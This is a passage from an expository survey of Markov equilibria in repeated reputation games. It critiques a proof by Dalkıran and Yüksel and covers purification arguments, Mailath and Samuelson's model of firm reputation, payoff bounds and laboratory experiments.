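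Their proof first removes the firm's private record, as described earlier. It then uses the fact that a buyer cares only about the firm's current action, so her choice depends on her posterior over that action. That posterior follows from the public belief, the firm's rule for the current period and any signal she sees before choosing.

For a game with a last period, Dalkıran and Yüksel group all histories that lead to the same belief. Within each group, they replace the firm's rules with the one that gives the highest payoff. They then repeat this step for each earlier period, working backward. In a game without a last period, discounting leads to a rule that does not depend on the date. Since the firm had no profitable deviation in the original equilibrium, they conclude that the new rule must give it the same payoff.

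The procedure amounts to solving

V(p) = max_α { (1 − δ)u(α, b(p, α)) + δ Σ_y ρ(y|α)V(φ(p, y; α)) },

where α is the normal firm's rule for the current period, such as working with probability 1/2. This resembles the Bellman equation behind the best-reply claim, but the rule now also affects the buyers' choice b and the updating formula φ.

Dalkıran and Yüksel's reward function averages the firm's payoff over all types, using the buyers' belief. The equation above instead uses only the normal type's payoffs and signal probabilities, because a normal firm knows its type. This correction does not affect the rest of the argument, since the belief and the rule still determine the current payoff and the distribution of the next belief.

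### Testing the proof

In the trigger-strategy example from the previous section, effort is observed and the commitment type always shirks. Once the firm has worked, the public belief that it is the commitment type is zero, even if it later shirks. The proof therefore puts the reward and the punishment in the same group and replaces both continuations with the better one, so the firm works even after it has shirked.

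The firm still earns 2 if it follows the new rule. But shirking no longer has consequences, so the firm would rather shirk in every period and earn 3. The new rule is therefore not part of an ordinary equilibrium. The firm had no profitable deviation in the original equilibrium, but that only rules out gains when the buyers' strategies stay the same, and the replacement also changed what buyers do after a lapse.

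Dalkıran and Yüksel avoid this problem by treating equilibrium as "Stackelberg in the policy space". The firm, as leader, in effect announces a policy and keeps to it, and buyers respond to it through their posterior on the current action.

This rules out punishments based on the record. The punishment in the trigger strategy lasts only because buyers expect the firm to shirk after a lapse. If the firm can announce its policy, it announces that it will work after a lapse. Buyers believe it and choose the high-priced product, so the punishment disappears.

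The two notions give different payoffs even in simple cases. Suppose everyone knows the firm is normal, later buyers see its effort, and δ is 0.9. If the firm can announce a policy, it promises to work exactly half the time. Buyers are then indifferent and, by assumption, choose the high-priced product, so the firm earns 2.5, the average of 2 and 3.

| Notion of equilibrium | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|
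| Ordinary Markov equilibrium | 1 |
| All ordinary equilibria | 1 to 2 |
| Announced policy | 2.5 |

The theorem is correct under the announced-policy notion. The firm always obtains the maximum V, and a Markov policy achieves it, so both sets of payoffs contain only V. The result does not extend to games in which each buyer's strategy is a fixed function of the public history, the usual assumption in perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

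The trigger strategy is a counterexample to that wider claim, because it yields a payoff of 2 while every Markov equilibrium yields 1. Buyers are never indifferent under this strategy, so neither version of the assumption about ties excludes it. Its timing matches Dalkıran and Yüksel's product-choice example, where buyers see only past outcomes. In their formal model, each buyer also sees a signal of the current action before she chooses, but the claim fails there too.

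Suppose everyone knows the firm is normal, and a good signal has probability 0.98 if the firm works and 0.58 if it shirks. In a Markov equilibrium, effort can help the firm only through the current buyer's response. Even if she chose the high-priced product after a good signal and the low-priced one after a bad signal, effort would gain the firm only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and cost it 1. The firm therefore shirks and earns 1. Now let buyers choose the high-priced product through the period of the first bad signal, and the low-priced one afterwards. With δ = 0.9, the firm earns about 1.85 by working. Shirking would save 0.1 today but reduce its expected future payoff by about 0.3.

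The same distinction applies to Dalkıran and Yüksel's finding that Markov payoffs vary continuously with the prior. When effort is observable and δ is above 1/2, the ordinary Markov payoff in the product-choice game is 1 if everyone knows the firm is normal, but it jumps to 2 if a type that always works has any positive probability.

Their calculation is still useful for ordinary games because V is an upper bound on the firm's equilibrium payoffs. The firm could announce its strategy from any ordinary equilibrium as a policy. Buyers would respond at least as favourably, since they already respond optimally to that strategy and would now break ties in the firm's favour.

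### Beliefs that record the past by accident

Noisy signals can turn some trigger strategies into Markov strategies. In the earlier example, a good signal has probability 0.8 after effort and 0.3 after shirking. Let δ be 0.9, and let the prior probability of a commitment type that always shirks be 0.2. In one equilibrium, a normal firm works until the first bad signal and then shirks forever, and buyers choose the high-priced product until that signal and the low-priced one afterwards. The firm earns about 1.36.

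While the firm works, each good signal multiplies the odds of the shirking type by 3/8, and a bad one multiplies them by 7/2. Good signals alone therefore never lead to the same belief as any number of good signals followed by a bad one. After the first bad signal, buyers expect both types to shirk, so the belief stops changing. One can therefore tell from the exact belief whether a bad signal has ever occurred, which is all the trigger strategy depends on.

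Buyers then choose the high-priced product at beliefs of 0.2 and 0.086, but the low-priced product at 0.110, which is the belief after two good signals and a bad one. Requiring behaviour to change only gradually with the belief would rule out this equilibrium, but the usual definition of a Markov strategy does not require this.

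## What justifies the Markov restriction where nothing forces it?

A reputation game with no last period often has equilibria in which players respond to more than the public belief, so an economist who considers only the Markov equilibria needs a reason for selecting them. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, list the usual reasons. Markov equilibria are simple, make sharp predictions, bring out the incentives that come from payoffs, and seem realistic where people do not coordinate on irrelevant past events. Bhaskar and colleagues add that few existing arguments rest on strategic considerations, and supply one that does.

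### Simplicity and relevance

Course notes from MIT motivate Markov equilibrium by objecting to "bootstrapping", in which expectations support themselves. Under a trigger strategy, buyers avoid a firm after a lapse because they expect it to shirk, and it shirks because they avoid it. The lapse does not change the firm's costs or technology, so Maskin and Tirole's payoff-relevant states exclude such events.

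The objection is that a player's payoff also depends on other people's future behaviour. If buyers will avoid a firm that has lapsed, the lapse matters to the firm as much as a rise in its costs would. Maskin and Tirole's test shows that players can consistently ignore such a detail, but not why they would start to.

Whether the public belief matters to buyers also depends on how they expect a normal firm to behave. If they expect it to work as hard as a committed firm, they expect high effort at every belief, so the belief makes no difference to them.

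Some non-Markov strategies are also simple. Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, note that an equilibrium in which players cooperate until someone deviates, and then switch to the Markov equilibrium, is about as easy to analyse. Wolitzky considers the Markov restriction fine for a descriptive model but problematic if the goal is a well-founded selection among equilibria.

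### What small private shocks rule out

Bhaskar and colleagues start from a chain-store game with no hidden types and infinitely many entrants. The incumbent remembers everything, but each entrant sees only what happened in the previous period. The incumbent gets 1 if the entrant stays out, 0 if it accommodates her and −c if it fights her. An entrant gains as much from being accommodated as she loses from a fight.

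Suppose entrants come in only after an accommodation. A patient incumbent then fights every entrant, including one who comes in after an accommodation. That entrant should therefore stay out, so the threat of entry is not credible.

Randomising gets around this problem. Let the incumbent fight half the time, whatever has happened, so that entrants are always indifferent. They can then enter with probability p after a fight or a period without entry, and with a higher probability q after an accommodation. The incumbent is willing to randomise if

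q − p = c/[δ(1 + c)].

With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the difference must be about 0.56. If p is 0, nobody ever enters. Entrants expect the same behaviour from the incumbent whether or not they have just seen an accommodation, but one who has seen it enters about 56% of the time.

Now give each player a small private payoff shock in every period, independent of all the others. One day an entrant slightly prefers to stay out, for example, or the incumbent finds fighting slightly cheaper. Exact indifference then almost never occurs, and the equilibrium falls apart in three steps:

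- The next entrant will see only what happens today. When the incumbent decides whether to fight, earlier events therefore do not affect its payoff from either action. Its shock leaves it with one best action, so its choice does not depend on those events.
- Today's entrant therefore faces the same chance of a fight whatever she saw yesterday. Her own shock also leaves her with one best action, so she ignores yesterday too.
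- Since entrants ignore the record, fighting deters nobody. If the shocks are small, the incumbent always accommodates and entrants always come in.

The general theorem covers games in which one player moves at a time, and every player except possibly one has a bounded life and sees only what happens during it. Eventually, no short-lived player remembers a given past event. The last of them who could respond to it has no reason to, and the same reasoning applies to the player before her. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that only Markov equilibria are purifiable, meaning that they can be approximated by equilibria of games with small shocks. A non-Markov equilibrium can't be approximated this way, whatever distribution the shocks have.

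With finitely many states and actions and observed moves, every stationary Markov equilibrium, including those in which players randomise, survives the private shocks for almost all payoffs. Players still appear to randomise to an outsider who cannot see the shocks, as the second buyer did in the packaging game once her tastes were private.

### Where the argument stops

If players move simultaneously, they can give each other a strict reason to respond to the past. In another version of the chain-store game, the incumbent must decide whether to fight before it knows whether anyone will enter, and preparing to fight costs it z even if nobody does. Suppose both players repeat "stay out, fight" if that was the last period's outcome, and otherwise the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates. A patient incumbent keeps paying z because one lapse would bring entry forever. Everyone strictly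 prefers the prescribed action after every record, so small shocks do not change what they do. The only Markov equilibrium has entry and accommodation in every period.

For the same reason, a version of the earlier trigger strategy remains an equilibrium of the product-choice game under small shocks when everyone knows the firm is normal. This holds even if buyers see only the last period's effort and purchase.

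The theorem also requires each signal to depend only on the current action. Suppose each player can pay 1 to give her predecessor 2, and sees only how many of the last two players paid. Nobody pays in the only Markov equilibrium, but having less information about the past makes a cooperative equilibrium possible, in which each player pays only when both predecessors did. A player who sees that just one of them paid cannot tell which. If she thinks it was the earlier one, she expects her successor to see at most one payment and give her nothing, so she does not pay. Bhaskar and colleagues show that this equilibrium survives small shocks.

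Even when moves are sequential, non-Markov equilibria can survive if players have long memories. Bhaskar and colleagues report that the equilibrium in which entrants enter 56% of the time after an accommodation survives if entrants remember everything. Trigger strategies also survive if a visible state records whether the incumbent has ever accommodated anyone, even though this state has no direct effect on payoffs. A public belief can support trigger strategies in the same way, as it did when its exact value revealed whether a bad signal had ever occurred.

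Standard reputation games therefore do not meet the theorem's conditions. In the product-choice game, the firm and the buyer move simultaneously and every buyer sees the whole public record. The firm also has a permanent private type, whereas the theorem allows no private payoff information except a shock that lasts one period. A game in which the firm's type is known, the buyer moves first and buyers have short records does meet the conditions, but the firm then has no reputation in the sense of a belief about its type. Adding a hidden type would not make that belief a sufficient state, because players would also need to know which signals are about to drop out of the record.

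For applied work on firms, Bhaskar and colleagues find the Markov assumption more convincing for investment, entry and exit than for day-to-day competition in prices or output, where choices are closer to simultaneous.

### What the restriction buys in applied work

*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), by Mailath and Samuelson, studies a firm that wants to show that it is not inept. A normal firm can work at a cost c, while an inept one always shirks. A good outcome is worth 1 to customers and a bad one 0, so customers pay in advance a price equal to the probability they assign to a good outcome. After each period, a new firm, either normal or inept, may take over without customers knowing.

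Mailath and Samuelson use their model to represent a large population of customers, each with her own private experience of the firm. A customer who has a bad meal at a restaurant does not know whether others did too, so customers would struggle to coordinate a punishment. To avoid the mathematics of private signals, Mailath and Samuelson let all customers see the same signal and use the Markov restriction to rule out coordinated punishments. They acknowledge that private signals do not always prevent players from rewarding and punishing one another, so the restriction is only an approximation.

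Their main positive result is that, if the cost of effort is low enough, there is a Markov equilibrium in which a normal firm always works. Suppose a good outcome has probability 0.8 after effort and 0.2 otherwise, and δ is 0.9. The firm is replaced with probability 0.1 each period, and half of the replacements are normal. If customers expect every normal firm to work, their belief that the firm is normal stays between about 0.07 and 0.93. Throughout that range, the next price is at least about 0.11 higher after a good outcome than after a bad one. This difference is enough to make a normal firm work at every belief if effort costs no more than about 0.05.

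Without replacements, a firm can build such a strong reputation that it would rather shirk. At a belief of 0.999, one more outcome changes the next price by only about 0.002. In the numerical example, a bad outcome exactly cancels a good one, so the possible beliefs form a ladder. If a normal firm shirks on some rung, both types behave alike there. The belief then stays on that rung and the price stays at its minimum of 0.2, so no firm would work to reach it. A firm that works on one rung must therefore work on every higher rung, but near the top effort is not worth its cost. Mailath and Samuelson conclude that in the only Markov equilibrium without randomisation, the firm never works. With replacements, the firm keeps working because customers always fear that it has been replaced.

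The Markov restriction does not have to be justified for the positive result, because a Markov equilibrium is still an equilibrium when other strategies are allowed. But the result does not imply that the firm will exert effort, because the firm always shirks in another Markov equilibrium.

The negative result depends on the Markov restriction. Suppose the prior probability of a normal firm is 1/2, effort costs 0.1, and there are no replacements. A normal firm can work until the first bad outcome and shirk forever after, with customers paying 0.2 from then on. This is an equilibrium because effort costs the firm 0.01 in discounted terms and raises its expected future payoff by at least 0.038. It is not Markov, because the firm works after one good outcome but shirks after two good ones and a bad one, although the belief is 0.8 in both cases. Wolitzky states the negative result for all sequential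 equilibria without randomisation, but the firm works in this one. Mailath and Samuelson give a similar example in which the punishment lasts only a fixed number of periods.

They also write that the negative result extends beyond the case where good and bad outcomes cancel. But the result cannot hold for all probabilities under the usual definition of a Markov strategy. If shirking produced a good outcome with probability 0.3 rather than 0.2, the same trigger strategy would still be an equilibrium, and it would be Markov because the exact belief would show whether a bad outcome had occurred.

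*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* also asks who would buy an established name. Competent newcomers tend to buy average reputations and build them up, because good outcomes can still improve an average reputation a great deal. Inept newcomers tend to buy either low reputations or high ones that they then run down, since a very high reputation takes many bad outcomes to destroy. These results require a name's value to depend only on customers' belief. Under a trigger strategy, a buyer would also want to know whether customers were punishing the name.

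### Bounds that hold in every equilibrium

Some conclusions about reputation require no equilibrium selection. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that a patient player can secure nearly the payoff he would get by publicly committing to his favourite action, provided that his opponents assign positive probability to a type that always plays it. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, and therefore in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, however many other commitment types are possible.

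Wolitzky gives the proof for observed actions. Let μ₀ be the prior probability of the type that always plays the favourite action a*. If the long-lived player always plays a*, Bayes' rule divides the current probability of this type by the probability that the opponent gave to a*. That can never lower it, and whenever she gave a* a probability below q, it rises by a factor of more than 1/q. Since it cannot exceed 1, the number of such periods is at most

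log μ₀ / log q.

Suppose μ₀ is 0.01 and opponents respond well whenever they expect a* with probability at least 0.8. If the long-lived player always plays a*, at most 20 opponents can respond badly. If he gets 2 from a good response and 0 from a bad one, he then earns at least 2δ²⁰, which is 1.64 when δ is 0.99 and 1.96 when δ is 0.999. His equilibrium strategy must earn at least as much, or he would switch to always playing a*. The same calculation gives the six unfavourable buyers in the earlier product-choice example.

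Opponents only have to expect a*. They may do so without being convinced that the player is committed, because they may think a normal player would choose it too. The count also doesn't restrict how they use the record.

Noisy signals make the proof harder, because an unlucky signal can lower the belief even if the player always chooses a*. Fudenberg and Levine extended the theorem to this case in 1992. Mailath and Samuelson present a shorter proof by Olivier Gossner, which measures how badly opponents forecast each signal. When the true probabilities are p(y) and an opponent expects q(y), her error is Σ_y p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]. If the player always chooses a*, the expected errors of all opponents add up to at most −log μ₀.

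In the product-choice example with noisy signals, a buyer who chooses the low-priced product while the firm is working makes an error of at least 0.137. With μ₀ = 0.01, the total error is at most 4.61, so a firm that always works meets fewer than 34 such buyers on average. With δ = 0.999, this firm earns at least 1.93.

The theorem puts a lower bound on payoffs but doesn't predict behaviour, and the bound can be too low to be useful. If the only commitment type always shirks, imitating it guarantees the firm only 1, and all the equilibria with payoffs between 1 and 2 remain. The bound also breaks down if opponents can avoid learning. In a purchase game, a customer first decides whether to buy, and the public sees the firm's effort only if she does. Even if the firm may be committed to high effort, in one equilibrium nobody buys and the firm earns nothing.

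Some upper bounds on payoffs also hold in every equilibrium. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki study a mechanic who knows whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine. A good mechanic has the same interests as his customers, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Customers see past repairs but not whether they were necessary. Once the next engine replacement would drive customers away, a good mechanic does a tune-up even on a car that needs an engine. Customers foresee this and stay away sooner, so the critical point moves earlier and the same reasoning applies again.

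If we assume that customers always hire a mechanic they know is good, then a patient mechanic is never hired. This assumption limits how players can use the record once the belief is certain. Wolitzky reports a slightly weaker result that doesn't need the assumption. In every Nash equilibrium, a good mechanic's payoff approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

### Strategies that work whatever players believe

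Hörner and Lovo (2009), in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information*, take the opposite approach to the Markov restriction. They study two long-lived players who may each have private information and who see all past actions. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply after every history, whatever he believes about the other's type. The strategies must therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium of each game the players would face if both knew the types. Players can respond freely to past actions, and they need neither a common prior nor Bayes' rule.

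This robustness is demanding, and Hörner and Lovo point out that some games have no such equilibrium. The product-choice game shows why if we apply the same requirement to its short-lived buyers:

- If the firm may be committed to shirking, a buyer must choose the low-priced product in case it is. Every buyer does so after every record, and a normal firm shirks and earns 1, as in the Markov equilibrium.
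- If the firm may be committed to working, every buyer must choose the high-priced product, even after a lapse. A normal firm would then always shirk, and a buyer who knew that it was normal would want the low-priced product. No belief-free equilibrium exists.

Belief-free equilibria are more useful when both players are long-lived. Hörner and Lovo find that when the players are equally patient, these equilibria restrict payoffs in much the same way as ordinary equilibria do when the informed player is infinitely more patient. In games of conflicting interests, where one player's favourite commitment holds the other to her minimum payoff, the committing player's lowest belief-free payoff equals the commitment payoff. Ordinary equilibria between equally patient players can give that player much less.

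### What people do in the laboratory

Vespa and Wilson tested whether people respond only to a visible state. Pairs of students played a prisoners' dilemma that could be in a low or a high state, with these payoffs:

| State | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 each | 30 for the cooperator, 125 for the defector | 60 each |
| High | 200 each | 130 for the cooperator, 280 for the defector | 190 each |

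The game started in the low state, moved to the high state only if both students cooperated, and returned to the low state only if both defected. After each period it continued with probability 0.75. Each student played 15 games with changing partners, and most versions of the experiment had 42 participants.

In the only symmetric Markov equilibrium, players cooperate in the low state and defect in the high one, so the state keeps alternating. Each player's discounted average payoff is about 139. If both always cooperate, each gets 175, and the threat of returning to the Markov equilibrium is enough to sustain cooperation.

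Most participants used the history to try to sustain efficient outcomes. About one-fifth of the sequences of choices fitted the Markov equilibrium, and almost none fitted other Markov strategies. Markov play became more common when a player's choice no longer affected the other's current payoff. When choices could not affect the next state, participants cooperated much less. *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2019) again found that participants responded to the rule governing how the state changes as theories of history-dependent play predict.

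Vespa and Wilson (2017) cite several other experiments, with many possible states, in which Markov predictions did well, and suggest that people may rely less on history as the number of states grows. The Markov assumption can also be useful when it is not quite true. In *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, Salz and Vespa (2020) had participants play a game of market entry and exit, estimated its parameters as if play were Markov, and used them to predict behaviour under different conditions. When they ran those conditions in the laboratory, the prediction errors caused by collusion were mostly modest.

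In all these games participants could see the state, whereas in a reputation game they have to infer the belief from the record. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested a game with a hidden type. In each of eight rounds, a lender decides whether to lend, and the borrower then repays or reneges. There is a small, known probability that the borrower prefers to repay. In equilibrium, a borrower who prefers to renege repays at first and reneges more often towards the end. Behaviour roughly followed this pattern. To explain the remaining differences, Camerer and Weigelt proposed that lenders already held a "homemade prior", a belief that about 17% of the borrowers with a reason to renege would repay anyway.

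Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, obtained similar results with the same parameters. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed in a direction the theory does not predict. Their estimates of the homemade prior also differed from Camerer and Weigelt's, so the homemade prior could not reconcile the theory with the data.

We can learn little from the lending experiments about whether people ignore the record when the belief is the same. The game has a known last round, which in the closely related chain-store game leaves little room for non-Markov play on the equilibrium path. A direct test would compare behaviour after different records that lead to the same belief. Homemade priors make this difficult, because an experimenter who does not know participants' priors cannot be sure which records lead them to the same belief.
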